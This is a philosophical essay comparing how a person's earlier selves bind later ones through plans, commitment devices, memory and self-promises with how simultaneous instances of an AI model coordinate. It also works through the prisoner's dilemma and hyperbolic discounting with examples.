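# One-way influence between successive selves and two-way influence among simultaneous instances of an AI model

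## Successive selves and simultaneous instances

Writers on choice over time often treat a person as a series of selves, one for each moment of decision, and ask how those selves manage to act as one. AI developers have recently met a similar problem because they run many instances of one model at once, and the work of those instances has to fit together. In both settings the parties are in some sense the same, yet their decisions can clash. The settings seem to differ in the direction of influence, since earlier selves can affect later ones but not the reverse, while simultaneous instances can affect each other.

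In *A Planning Agent’s Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes a person who knows in the morning that she will want to drink heavily at a party that evening. She thinks this would be a bad idea, but she knows that her judgement will shift at the party in favour of drinking more, then shift back afterwards and leave her with regrets. So she resolves to drink only one glass. In the evening she can keep or drop this resolve, but nothing she does then can change what she thought or decided in the morning.

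*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two software developers, each with a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. One developer asks for a list to be sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other asks for an option to sort it in descending order. Both requests involve the same sorting instruction, and if each agent rewrites it for its own developer, the two versions can work separately but fail when combined. In the experiments, both agents run on the same model. If they work at the same time and can exchange messages, either can announce its plan and change it if the other objects.

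The claimed difference is that a morning self can affect an evening self but not the reverse, while two processes running side by side can each affect what the other does next. Bratman, writing about humans, says that when people act together, each one's conduct normally affects the other's, whereas a single person's present conduct can influence her later conduct but never the reverse. He uses this point to argue against the idea that a person's selves bargain with one another.

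In bargaining, parties whose interests partly conflict reach terms through offers and replies. Self-governance over time means guiding one's conduct by plans that one still endorses whenever one acts. The open question is whether the coordination of AI processes is more like bargaining or self-governance over time. "Successive selves" is only a way of modelling one person at different times, with each self choosing at its own time. Bratman keeps the ordinary view that there is one agent, who acts now and acts again later.

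### Weights, context and instances

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into further text. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use, so conversations don't change them. The context varies from run to run. It is the text the model is working from: its instructions, the user's messages, the files it has opened and its own output so far. An instance is one running process of a model, with its own context. Copies are instances that run on the same weights, even if their contexts differ.

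Two copies therefore share everything that training put into the weights but, by default, nothing that has happened since. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature that lets several instances of the company's Claude models work on one project. A new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and receives a starting prompt from the lead instance, but it does not receive the lead's conversation history.

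*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents each received half of a calculation and a store for notes. Neither was told that the other was present, and each agent's context held only its own instructions and the record of its own steps. When both agents could read the same store, nearly every pair in the comparison reached the right answer. When each had a private store with an identical interface, no pair did. Although the agents had the same weights, each could get the missing number only through text the other had written.

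"The same AI" can mean several things. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes identical weights, shared context and access to a common memory, among other senses, and any of these can hold without the others. Someone who duplicates an agent also has to decide how much to copy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) lists the choices: the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. A copy made in the last way shares the original's past, but their contexts can diverge from then on.

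Each instance also runs through time, producing text piece by piece, and every piece depends on what is already in the context. A plan written at the start of a job shapes the edits that follow, but those edits cannot change what the instance originally planned. So an instance has both relations at once. With its own later steps, it is like the person in the morning, and with its peers, it may be like one developer at a table with another. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. It examines how one agent can continue while the model and the server underneath it change, and leaves concurrent instances as a further problem that will need its own policy, since two copies with identical memories cannot both be the sole authorised successor.

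People stand in both relations too, of course. The comparison is between the relations, and only loosely between humans and machines.

### Influence, anticipation and correlation

Three things can make one party's choice fit another's, and arguments about copies go wrong easily when they run together.

A influences B when A's acts make a difference to what B does later. Influence is one-way if A can influence B but B cannot influence A, and two-way if each can influence the other. An earlier self exerts one-way influence on a later self mainly through commitment devices and plans. A commitment device is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of a worker who never manages to save and signs up for automatic deductions from her pay, with a penalty for taking the money out and a month's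 notice for leaving the scheme. The penalty makes it more expensive for her later self to spend the savings. A plan is a milder instrument, an intention formed in advance that settles a question and guides later choices without removing options. The one-glass resolve is a plan because the rest of the bottle is still available.

Anticipation means acting now on a forecast of what another self or agent will do. The woman makes her morning resolve only because she expects to be tempted at the party. Her forecast that morning causes the resolve, so the party has no influence backwards in time. She would have made the same resolve even if the host had later cancelled at noon. Bratman allows for this when he says that anticipating later thought and action can affect what a person does now. Instances can anticipate as well. In one arrangement that Mediratta and colleagues tested, each agent learned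 that a peer was at work but could not contact it, so any adjustment to the peer had to rest on a guess.

Correlation is the tendency of copies to choose alike because they are built alike, with no influence between them. An accident in one run by Abrahamsson and colleagues gives an example. Besides the two agents with the halved calculation, the run contained two others on the same model, each with a separate puzzle about the eighth term of a number sequence. Both checked the store and found it empty. They then saved their answers seconds apart under the same label, "eighth_term", without looking again, so neither had copied the other. Similar wording in the two tasks also pushed them towards that label, so their shared weights explain only part of the match. One agent then influenced the other, because the later entry overwrote the earlier one. The agent that had saved first came back to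 find the other's number under its own label, judged it wrong, and submitted its own answer.

A person's successive selves are no doubt correlated too, because they share habits and temperament. But memory and plans also connect them, so the correlation is hard to observe on its own. With copies of a model, an experimenter can cut every channel between them and see what agreement is left.

### Running at the same time is not enough

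The arrangements that Mediratta and colleagues compared show why we can't assume that influence is one-way between parties who exist one after another and two-way between parties who exist at the same time.

| Arrangement of instances A and B | Same time? | Can A affect B? | Can B affect A? | Influence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sealed parallel runs: each edits its own copy of the files, and nobody combines the results until both have stopped | Yes | No | No | None |
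| Hand-off: A ends, and B starts from the files or notes that A left | No | Yes | No | One-way |
| Shared message board: both can post and read while they work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two-way |

A hand-off is the passing of notes, files or a summary from an instance that ends to one that starts later. Influence runs only from the earlier instance to the later one, as it does from the morning to the evening of the party. Simultaneous instances that are sealed off from each other have less influence on one another than a hand-off provides between instances that never coexist. Two-way influence comes from a channel that both instances can use while each still has something left to decide.

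The direction of influence does not depend on whether the parties are one person or several. Bratman mentions the building of a cathedral over generations, in which the early masons shape the work of later masons, who cannot affect them in return. The masons are different people, but influence runs one way between them, as it does between the earlier and later stages of a single life.

Instances can influence each other through a channel that carries no messages. Anthropic warns that two teammates editing the same file will overwrite each other's work, and an overwrite is a crude form of influence. A channel makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mediratta and colleagues found that some agents read their messages late or never, and a message has no influence on an agent that never reads it.

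One of their arrangements is hard to place in the table. Two agents took turns on the same files, A then B then A then B, so A could respond to what B had done even though they never worked at the same moment. Whether this is two-way influence depends on what "A" refers to. If it means whoever is working on the first developer's request, the influence is two-way. But the experimenters define a turn as one invocation of an agent. If A's second turn starts with a fresh context, B's response reaches a successor with the same task rather than the instance that acted first, and the exchange is a chain of one-way hand-offs between instances.

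Commercial tools mix these arrangements. Anthropic describes its coding product as having some sessions that report only to the user, helper instances called subagents that report back to the conversation that started them, and teammates that message each other directly. The comparison with selves depends on which row a given pair of instances is in.

### Conflict, and the prisoner's dilemma

The direction of influence doesn't determine what the parties want. When they want the same result and only have to match or divide their actions to get it, they have a coordination problem. Mediratta and colleagues give an example in which two agents write parts of the same program. One writes a lookup function that returns a list, and the other writes a caller that expects a dictionary, which stores the same data differently. Either format would work, but the program fails because the agents picked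 different ones.

Other situations involve a real conflict of interest, and the standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. In each entry of the table, the first payoff goes to the player named on the left and the second to the player named at the top. Higher payoffs are better.

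| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Row cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Row defects** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and the numbers here are one example. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for Row either way, and the same holds for Column. So two players who each reason correctly about their own payoffs get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

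The robbers in their separate cells are like sealed parallel runs, because neither can make an offer or answer one. If they are replicas, so alike that they will very probably do the same thing, each player's move may be evidence of the other's. Let q be the probability that their moves match. A player who treats her own move as evidence expects 3q from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, from defecting, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7, about 71 per cent. The objection is that her move does not cause the replica's. However alike they are, she gains by defecting, by 2 points if the replica cooperates and by 1 if it defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the dispute still has committed people on each side. It is less exotic than it once was when applied to copies of a model, but it concerns only the correlation between their moves, not whether the copies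 can affect each other.

Philosophers have also applied the prisoner's dilemma to the successive selves of one person. In an example that goes back to Derek Parfit, a patient wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Every day for ten years he may turn it up one setting and collect a thousand dollars, or leave it alone and get nothing. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each day it seems reasonable to turn it up. By the end the pain is so bad that he would give all his money to return to the first setting. Each day's self can be modelled as one player in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, except that the players move in order and each knows what the earlier ones did. Two robbers who met repeatedly could reward or punish each other's previous moves, but the patient's later selves cannot reward or punish the earlier ones.

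## How an earlier self binds a later one

By the time the patient with the electrical device is in agony, he cannot change his earlier selves' decisions to turn up the current, but an early self could have influenced the later ones. On the first day, he could have broken the dial, which would be a commitment device; left a written warning beside it, which would work through memory; or made a plan never to go past the tenth setting. These methods differ in how much they leave the later self to decide.

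### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose a woman will choose at time t1 between receiving 9 units of a good immediately and receiving 10 units one step later, at t2. She values anything she can have now in full and anything in the future at half, no matter how far off it is. Economists write this factor as β = 0.5.

| Judged at | 9 at t1 | 10 at t2 | She prefers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| t0 | 4.5 | 5 | to wait for the 10 |
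| t1 | 9 | 5 | to take the 9 |

At t0 she halves both rewards, so she prefers the larger one. At t1 she halves only the larger one, the 10, so she prefers the smaller one. She has learned nothing new and still weighs rewards by the same rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a preference reversal and cites psychological experiments suggesting that humans and other animals discount the future in ways that produce it.

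Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when a person's plans will survive her own later review. In his model, a person at time τ picks the path of consumption that maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the satisfaction that consumption C gives at time t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t lies from the present. As the present moves on, the weights move with it. Strotz showed that she will confirm her original plan at every later date only if λ(t) = kᵗ, so that each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. The woman's weights break this rule, because the first step of delay halves a reward and the second takes nothing more off.

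Impatience alone would not cause the conflict. If she halved a reward for every step of delay, the 9 would be worth 4.5 at t0 and the 10 would be worth 2.5. She would plan to take the 9 and would still take it at t1.

Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in someone who is at odds with herself in this way, as long as she takes the conflict into account. She can precommit, arranging matters now so that her later self will comply, or she can use what he called consistent planning, giving up any plan she won't follow and picking the best of the rest. Suppose that at t0 someone offers her 4.7 immediately in exchange for the whole prospect. If she trusts herself to wait, she refuses, because waiting looks worth 5. But at t1 she takes the 9, which was worth only 4.5 to her at t0. If she foresees this, she accepts the 4.7.

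### Commitment devices

At t0 the woman values waiting 0.5 more than taking the 9, so she would pay up to 0.5 to make sure she waits. The device she buys can either remove the 9 or penalize her for taking it. A penalty due at t1 must exceed 4, because by then she values waiting at only 5. A penalty due at t2 must exceed 8, because her later self will count it at half.

Strotz thought people bought commitment devices all the time. He pointed to insurance policies and to Christmas Clubs, savings schemes whose low returns made them hard to justify as investments. He took his own salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest. He was puzzled that people didn't use such devices more. His explanation was that people don't know what they will want or what will turn up, so they also pay to keep their options open.

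Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, collected everyday cases, such as the alarm clock across the room and the house with no liquor in it. He distinguished them from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who isn't hungry after breakfast can still order sensibly for dinner, because she wants her evening preferences to decide the matter. By contrast, a man who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film wants to defeat his evening preferences. Schelling said he would pay extra for a room with the set disconnected.

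The classic case is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The crew, who cannot hear him because they have wax in their ears, follow this earlier order when he signals to be freed. Schelling credits Jon Elster, author of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), with the point that usually only one of the two selves is a strategist. That self looks ahead and arranges constraints, while the other is absorbed in the moment.

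Ulysses also depends on his sailors, and many of Schelling's devices likewise depend on a third party who will be there with the later self. This is a weakness, because the later self can plead with that person. The law gives little help. In America, Schelling noted, a guest at a weight-loss camp cannot legally bind the managers to hold him once he asks to leave. He can bind himself by enlisting in the army, because the army has its own interest in holding him to the contract.

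Schelling wasn't sure that stronger commitment devices would be a good thing. The wrong self might use one first, to protect its power to keep liquor in the office. Or a man might arrange to forfeit money if anyone sees him smoking, then learn that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. The earlier self who set the terms can't revise them in response to this news, and an easy way out for such cases would also let him out in moments of ordinary weakness.

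### Memory

A later self starts from what earlier selves left in memory or on paper, so an earlier self can influence it by choosing what to record. Schelling suggests that a person who won't get out of bed cannot remember or picture the consequences of staying there. A note beside the clock about his nine o'clock meeting reminds him of them, but it doesn't prevent him from staying in bed or add a penalty for doing so. Schelling also imagines a record meant for other people, a forehead tattoo with a request that bartenders not serve the wearer.

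An earlier self can also bind a later one by withholding information. Seneca writes that after Julius Caesar won the civil war, he found folders of letters sent to his rival Pompey by men who had been neutral or on the other side, and burned the letters. Seneca says Caesar was usually moderate in anger but preferred to avoid any chance of it. The later Caesar still had the power to punish these men but lacked the information he needed to do so.

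An earlier self can also influence a later one more subtly, through framing. At the party, the woman who resolved to drink one glass may remember this as a decision she made with a clear head or as a mood she was in that morning, depending partly on how she put it to herself at the time. An AI instance that writes notes for a successor likewise chooses what to include and how to describe it.

Memory gives an earlier self only weak control over a later one, in that the later self knows things the earlier self could only forecast and can set the record aside. The control is stronger where the record is unclear or incomplete, because the later self cannot ask what an ambiguous line meant or what was in the letters.

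### Plans

Bratman illustrates what plans do with a candidate who expects to have little time to think at an evening interview, so she decides that morning how she will handle certain questions. The decision settles the matter, so she doesn't have to work it out under pressure. It also leaves her with further problems to solve, such as which examples to have ready, and rules out options that don't fit. When the questions come, it guides her answers. Bratman says the morning's intention persists, shapes her thinking along the way and becomes the intention she acts on in the evening, rather than reaching a "ghostly hand" across the day.

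Plans are usually partial and come in layers. A student can keep her plan to earn a law degree while switching from criminal law to tort law, and the larger plan still connects her earlier and later conduct. On Bratman's view, sticking with criminal law when she has good reason to switch would be mere stubbornness.

It is harder to explain why a plan should carry any weight once the time comes to act. Bratman takes up Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who sees the two as values he cannot compare. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he cares about, so he may be governing himself at each moment, but Bratman holds that the switch makes him less self-governing over time. Bratman first argues for this from the function of plans, which is to settle questions,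 but he admits that the argument is not conclusive. A critic can reply that a plan needs to hold only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour it, and the young man never thought that.

John Broome's example of Abraham and Isaac, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how switching can do harm. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are also values that no one can weigh against each other. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and he may reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But together these two decisions lead to a worse result than never having gone, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son.

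A plan binds a later self differently from a rope. Bratman says that Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself over time but does not govern himself. Self-governance over time requires that he govern himself at each relevant moment, and the ropes prevent that while the Sirens sing. In the example with numbers, a locked box that keeps the 9 out of reach would get the woman her 10 just as the ropes get Ulysses past the Sirens. If she waits with the 9 within reach, she governs herself, as long as she still stands by the plan at t1.

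But at t1 she values taking the 9 at 9 and waiting for the 10 at 5, so it is unclear why she should stand by her earlier intention. Bratman's answer appeals to regret. As *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (Hinchman 2016) explains it, a person who forms an intention must expect that she won't later regret carrying it out and that she would regret dropping it. She looks back from "plan's end", after which her attitude to the action will not change again. At t2 the woman will probably be glad to have 10 when she might have had 9, but this requires an extra assumption about how she weighs the past, because β covers only how she weighs the future.

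The same condition limits what an earlier self can do by planning. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or so. He pays in the morning, whether or not you go on to drink. You would gladly drink it for the money, but by noon you will have the money and no reason to drink. Because you can see this at midnight, it seems you cannot form the intention. The rules exclude a machine that would force the toxin on you at noon, because it would solve the problem. A commitment device can work even if the later self sees no point in complying, but the earlier self cannot form a plan that it expects the later self to have good reason to abandon.

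### The missing trade

At t0 the woman would pay up to 0.5 to lock the 9 away. At t1, once it is locked away, she would pay up to 4 to get it out, since she then values it at 9 and the wait at 5. If two people in the same room held these valuations instead, they could trade. Suppose Ann values the outcomes as the woman does at t0 and holds the key, while Ben values them as she does at t1. If Ben pays Ann 2 to open the box, Ann gets 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 instead of 5, and Ben gets 9 − 2 = 7 instead of 5. Any price between 0.5 and 4 leaves both better off.

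The woman cannot make this trade with herself. At t1 she has a motive to pay, but the self who would have to accept the money and leave the box open made her decision at t0. Schelling thought it hard, though perhaps not impossible, for selves to negotiate when they are never present together. He raised the idea that each might hire an attorney to bargain for it. That could make sense for selves who alternate, as Jekyll and Hyde do, because each has a turn to give instructions. The t1 self has had no turn before t0, so the t0 self would have to pick any attorney who represented the t1 self then.

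Borrowing seems to get round the difficulty, because it moves money from later to earlier. Suppose that at t0 the woman takes an interest-free loan of 2, due at t1, and leaves the box open. By the standards of t0, she has 2 now, plus half of 9, minus half of the 2 she will repay, for a total of 5.5, which is more than the 5 she would get by locking the box. By the standards of t1, she has 9 − 2 = 7, which is also more than 5. Any loan between 1 and 4 beats locking the box by both standards, so the later self seems able to pay the earlier one to leave it open.

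The earlier self hasn't made a bargain with the later one, because she sets the terms alone. She can borrow 6, which leaves the later self with 3, less than the locked box was worth. She can also borrow 2 and still lock the box. By the standards of t0, that gives her 6 instead of the 5.5 she would get by leaving it open as the bargain requires, and the later self again has 3. Unlike Ben, the later self could not have refused either deal.

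Strotz regarded all purchases on credit as precommitments, often ones that exchange future costs for a present pleasure. He expected the later self to try to default, and said the arrangement works because the later self cannot. The later self can still ask the lender for easier terms. The lender is present at both dates and can bargain with each self, but only separately.

Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared him to a family of brothers. The eldest divides the income from an estate each year, and everyone knows that each year the eldest will die and the next will take over. The brother in charge may want to tie up the money in an irrevocable trust, or to give his favourites much more while he can. The comparison describes the shifting of power well, but unlike a future self, the younger brothers already exist while the eldest rules, so they can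 offer him something.

### Promises to oneself

A promise might seem to supply the missing party. If the woman promises herself at t0 that she will wait, someone has a claim on her at t1, and she needs that person's permission to take the 9.

The obvious candidate for promisee is the woman herself at t1, but then the promise looks empty. Rosati's *The Importance of Self-Promises* states the worry that someone who is both promisor and promisee can release herself at will and so was never really bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces the thought to Hobbes, who held that a sovereign is not subject to the law because he can repeal it whenever he likes. In 1959 Marcus Singer turned this thought into a short argument. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A. Whoever has a right can give it up and release the other party. But no one can release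 himself from an obligation, so no one has duties to himself.

Another candidate is the self who made the promise. The Prindle Institute (2019) describes a view on which someone who breaks a resolution breaks a promise to a historical version of herself. That earlier self can't release the later one from the promise. Daniel Kading, one of Singer's early critics, described a similar case in which A promises B to do something after B's death. B can no longer release A, yet A still seems to owe it. On this reading, a self-promise would be stricter than most promises to other people, because the later self would stay bound even if waiting turned out to be pointless.

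In *Promises to the Self* (2009), Habib argues that we can make promises to ourselves, a view he found almost uniformly rejected in the literature. To show that we can owe things to ourselves, he gives the example of an army paymaster, who owes herself her wages in the same sense that she owes another soldier his. According to the Prindle Institute, he also responds to the objection that we can release ourselves from such promises by treating this power as evidence of the normative power behind promises in general.

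Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) gives the fullest defence of self-release. He thinks Hobbes and Singer confuse being able to free oneself from a duty with already being free of it. A sovereign who can repeal a law is still bound by it until he does. Muñoz makes the point formally with a law that bans baking birthday cakes but allows petitions for exemption. Someone may petition, and may bake if they have petitioned, but it doesn't follow that they may bake without petitioning.

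This rescues the promise, but Muñoz concedes that a duty one can easily waive gives no reason to comply. Suppose I have promised you a lift from the airport and know that you would gladly release me if I rang. The promise gives me a reason not to abandon you without ringing, but no reason to drive there, because I could just as well ring. Similarly, the woman at t1 has a reason not to take the 9 while her promise stands, but she can cancel the promise in deciding to take the 9. Such a promise therefore barely binds a later self. Muñoz leaves a little room for something stronger, since he says that a person may release herself from a duty not to cause herself significant harm if she takes the choice seriously and has fairly decent reasons. She would at least have to stop and think before cancelling a self-promise with that condition. She may also have other kinds of reasons to comply, for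 instance if she treats this choice as one of a series and wants to be able to rely on her own word.

On Paul Schofield's view, which Muñoz discusses, the person who could release someone from a duty to himself is his future self. A smoker has a duty to himself not to give himself cancer, and he cannot waive it now because he would have to do so from a perspective he will have only in the future. This gives the later self a claim on the earlier one, so the view would count against the woman who borrows 6 at t0 and leaves the debt for t1. Muñoz objects that the view would also forbid sensible trade-offs. A patient who agrees to have his wisdom teeth out cannot get consent from his later, groggy self in the chair either, yet he surely does nothing wrong.

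### A story for a still later self

Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, compares forming an intention to telling a story. He thinks it is neither a promise to oneself nor a way of tying oneself to the mast. The self who will act is a character in the story, and the audience is a still later self who will look back once the plan is complete. In the example with numbers, the woman at t0 tells the story, the woman at t1 appears in it, and the woman at t2 hears it.

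Hinchman developed this view to explain how it can be rational to follow through on an intention that you would have dropped if you had reconsidered it. The woman at t1 is in this position, because she would choose the 9 if she reopened the question. A dieter facing the dessert tray may likewise find her intention unfortunate, even unfair. On Hinchman's account, she can still keep to it without reopening the question if she can see how her conduct will make sense at the end of the plan. He concedes that he only sketches why the acting self should find this influence rational. His main subject is the authority a person claims when she forms the intention.

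Hinchman also thinks that Bratman's condition about regret refers to the wrong future. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents. You plan to spend a last week with them and show them your love, and you fully expect to regret this once the cult has changed you. If expected regret were enough to prevent an intention, you couldn't form this one, and clearly you can. Hinchman concludes that plan's end is a point of view you project from the values behind the intention, whatever you actually expect to feel. You must be able to foresee that, from that point of view, you won't regret having trusted yourself. You therefore don't expect ever to become the still later self whose judgement steadies you through that week.

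## Whether successive selves can bargain with each other

The woman could not make a deal with her later self over a single choice between 9 now and 10 later. Some writers nevertheless think that people resist temptation by something like bargaining. The philosopher Edward McClennen looked for fair terms between a person's earlier and later selves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats willpower as a truce that holds because each self has a stake in what the next ones do.

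### A fair bargain

McClennen sought, in words that Bratman quotes, "a theory of what constitutes a fair bargain between one's different, time-defined selves". A case from Thoma (2016), in *negotiating with myself*, helps to show the appeal of the idea. You are thinking of going to a conference in a beautiful city. It would be useful for your work, and good friends will be there. But you have deadlines, and you recently decided to be more frugal and live more healthily, so you conclude that if you go, you should pass up the city's temptations. Suppose you also expect to see things differently once you arrive, and that you rank the options like this:

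| | First | Second | Third |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Before the trip | Go and hold back | Stay at home | Go and indulge |
| In the city | Go and indulge | Go and hold back | Stay at home |

If you foresee the change, you stay at home, because you expect that going would mean indulging. Yet at both times you would rather go and hold back than stay at home. The earlier self could offer the trip, and the later self could hold back in return. A commitment device, such as leaving your bank card behind, might get the same result, but such devices have drawbacks that a kept bargain would avoid.

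Bratman doubts that this could be a bargain. Each party to a bargain can respond to whether the other keeps its side. But the self who offered the trip is gone by the time the later self has to hold back, so it cannot respond to what the later self does. Bratman made a related point against Ainslie in an earlier essay, "Planning and Temptation", and he credits Frank Döring with another against McClennen.

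Taken alone, the point about responding seems to rule out some real bargains. A dying woman can leave her nephew the house in return for his word that he will look after her dog. She won't be there to see whether he does, but the two have plainly struck a bargain, because he could have refused or asked for something towards the vet's bills. Your self in the city had no such chance, because by the time it could object you had already taken the trip. Bratman stresses that the earlier self cannot enforce the terms, but the later self's inability to agree to them looks at least as damaging.

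A defender of McClennen could say that the bargain is hypothetical, made up of the terms both selves would accept if they could meet. That might show that the plan is fair to both. It is less clear why an agreement that nobody made gives the later self, who already has the trip, a reason to pay for it.

### Ainslie's repeated game

Ainslie looks to still later selves to enforce such bargains. He starts from hyperbolic discounting, the claim that people and animals value future events in inverse proportion to their expected delay. Such discounting produces reversals like the woman's. Ainslie describes the relationship between successive states of motivation as limited warfare, since the selves share some aims but each wants an exception for itself.

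He thinks a person can partly settle this conflict by treating her choices as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. She sees today's choice as a test case for the ones to come. If she gives in, she loses confidence that she will hold out later, and so has less reason to hold out at all.

Suppose the woman will face the choice between 9 and 10 not once but n times, and that her choice today settles how she will choose every time. At the moment of the first choice, the two policies are worth

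always waiting: 5n

always taking: 9 + 4.5(n − 1) = 4.5n + 4.5.

With nine choices, the policies tie at 45. From ten choices on, waiting wins, at first by 50 to 49.5.

She would do better still to take the 9 today and wait on every later occasion. With ten choices, her prospects as she values them today are:

| | Later selves all wait | Later selves all take |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **She waits today** | 50 | 45.5 |
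| **She takes today** | 54 | 49.5 |

These numbers fall in the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma, 54 > 50 > 49.5 > 45.5. Whatever the later selves do, she gains 4 by taking the 9 today, so waiting makes sense only if it changes what they do, or at least what she can expect of them. To her, each later wait is worth only 0.5 more than a later lapse, so a lapse today leaves her worse off only if it reduces the number of later waits she can expect by more than eight. If she has 80 choices ahead of her, a lapse does this by lowering her chance of waiting at each of them by a little over ten percentage points.

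The truce would still collapse in a series of exactly ten choices. At the third choice only eight remain, and always taking is then worth 40.5 against 40 for always waiting. So the third self will take the 9 even if she thinks her choice determines all the later ones. The first two selves can work this out, so they have nothing to protect by waiting. The truce needs a series with no known end. If another choice follows each one with probability p, always waiting is worth 5/(1 − p) and always taking is worth 9 + 4.5p/(1 − p). Waiting is worth more when p exceeds 8/9, and every later self faces the same calculation as the first. Choices about eating, drinking and getting up in the morning roughly fit this pattern, but a temptation at a conference in a city you will never visit again fits only if you count it with other temptations.

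This all assumes that people's preferences really do reverse. Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, suspect that people who choose money today over more money later may simply doubt that the experimenter will pay them later. If both payments are in the future, that doubt applies to both and no longer favours the earlier one. They cite an experiment in which offering the earlier payment immediately, rather than after 30 days, raised measured discount rates by an average of 28 percentage points, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 52.

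But this design could not detect the woman's problem, because she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate and would look perfectly patient if both payments were delayed. Harrison and Lau acknowledge that the design can't distinguish preferences like hers from discounting at a constant rate. They also cite a large panel field experiment that tested directly for inconsistency over time and found people's choices strikingly consistent. That result is harder to dismiss, though money may not tempt people as a second glass of wine does. Ainslie still called the evidence for hyperbolic discounting overwhelming in his reply to commentators, *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005).

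### Prediction or bargaining

When one of two people in a repeated game cheats, the other can retaliate, and the cheat is still there to suffer for it. Suppose instead that Tuesday's self takes the 9. Wednesday's self remembers this, expects little of Thursday's self, and takes the 9 too. She does so because it is her better option once she has given up on the series, not to punish anyone. Tuesday's self can no longer respond by behaving better, so Wednesday's lapse could have affected her choice only if she predicted it.

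Luca Ferrero raised this sort of doubt in a 2005 commentary on Ainslie. He agreed that commitments get part of their force from what a present action predicts about later ones, but he thought one could defend that claim without an analogy to bargaining between people. He was unconvinced by the picture of the will as a competition, whether between passing selves or lasting interests. The sums above support him, at least in part. They require a woman who cares about her future and treats her own conduct as a guide to it, but no second party for her to bargain with.

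A lapse could predict later lapses for two reasons. It might cause them, because she remembers it and loses heart, or it might only reveal that she is the sort of person who lapses. If it only reveals this, she is in the position of the prisoner whose cellmate is a replica, and anyone who would confess in that case should take the 9 in this one. If it causes later lapses, she has an ordinary reason to wait, which both sides of the dispute about replicas can accept. This causal reason is available to a person because she remembers her earlier choices, but when copies have no channel between them, one copy's choice can only be evidence of what the others will do.

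In *Intention isn't indivisible*, Ainslie and Gault (1997) deny the psychologist Howard Rachlin's claim that the bargaining model requires interacting parts within the person. Rachlin's rival theory is that people control themselves by choosing whole patterns of behaviour over single acts. Ainslie and Gault keep the bargaining model because they think it explains features of ordinary self-control that Rachlin's theory does not predict.

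Self-control looks most like haggling when people make exceptions to their own rules. The woman who resolved to drink one glass might tell herself that tonight doesn't count because it is a wedding. Whether her confidence survives depends on whether her later selves accept the exception or decide it was an excuse. Ainslie sees this as a threat to willpower, since a person can always look for reasons why a later self shouldn't count an indulgence as a lapse. Tonight's self proposes a reading of the rule and tomorrow's self accepts or rejects it, but tonight's self can't then come back with a narrower exception. Similarly, when a court makes an exception to a rule, later courts decide how far the exception reaches without negotiating with the judges who made it.

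A forecast can also support a resolution without a series of choices. As Ferrero explains in a later paper, the philosopher David Velleman holds that forming an intention means coming to believe that one will act in a certain way. On his view, people want to know themselves, and once they hold this belief, they can satisfy that desire only by acting as they expected. Velleman thinks this extra motive is normally enough to decide what they do. In the woman's case, it would have to be worth more than 4, however many choices lay ahead.

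### Reasoning as a team

Even if the selves could sign a contract, it isn't obvious how it would help a person facing temptation. Thoma points out that both of her options look irrational. If she gives in, she does worse by her own standards than if she had held out, which would also have spared her the burden of a commitment device. If she holds out, she acts against her preferences at the time. If those present preferences determine what is rational for her, an agreement with an earlier self gives her no reason to act against them. If her more lasting concerns determine it, they may already favour holding out, in which case the agreement adds nothing.

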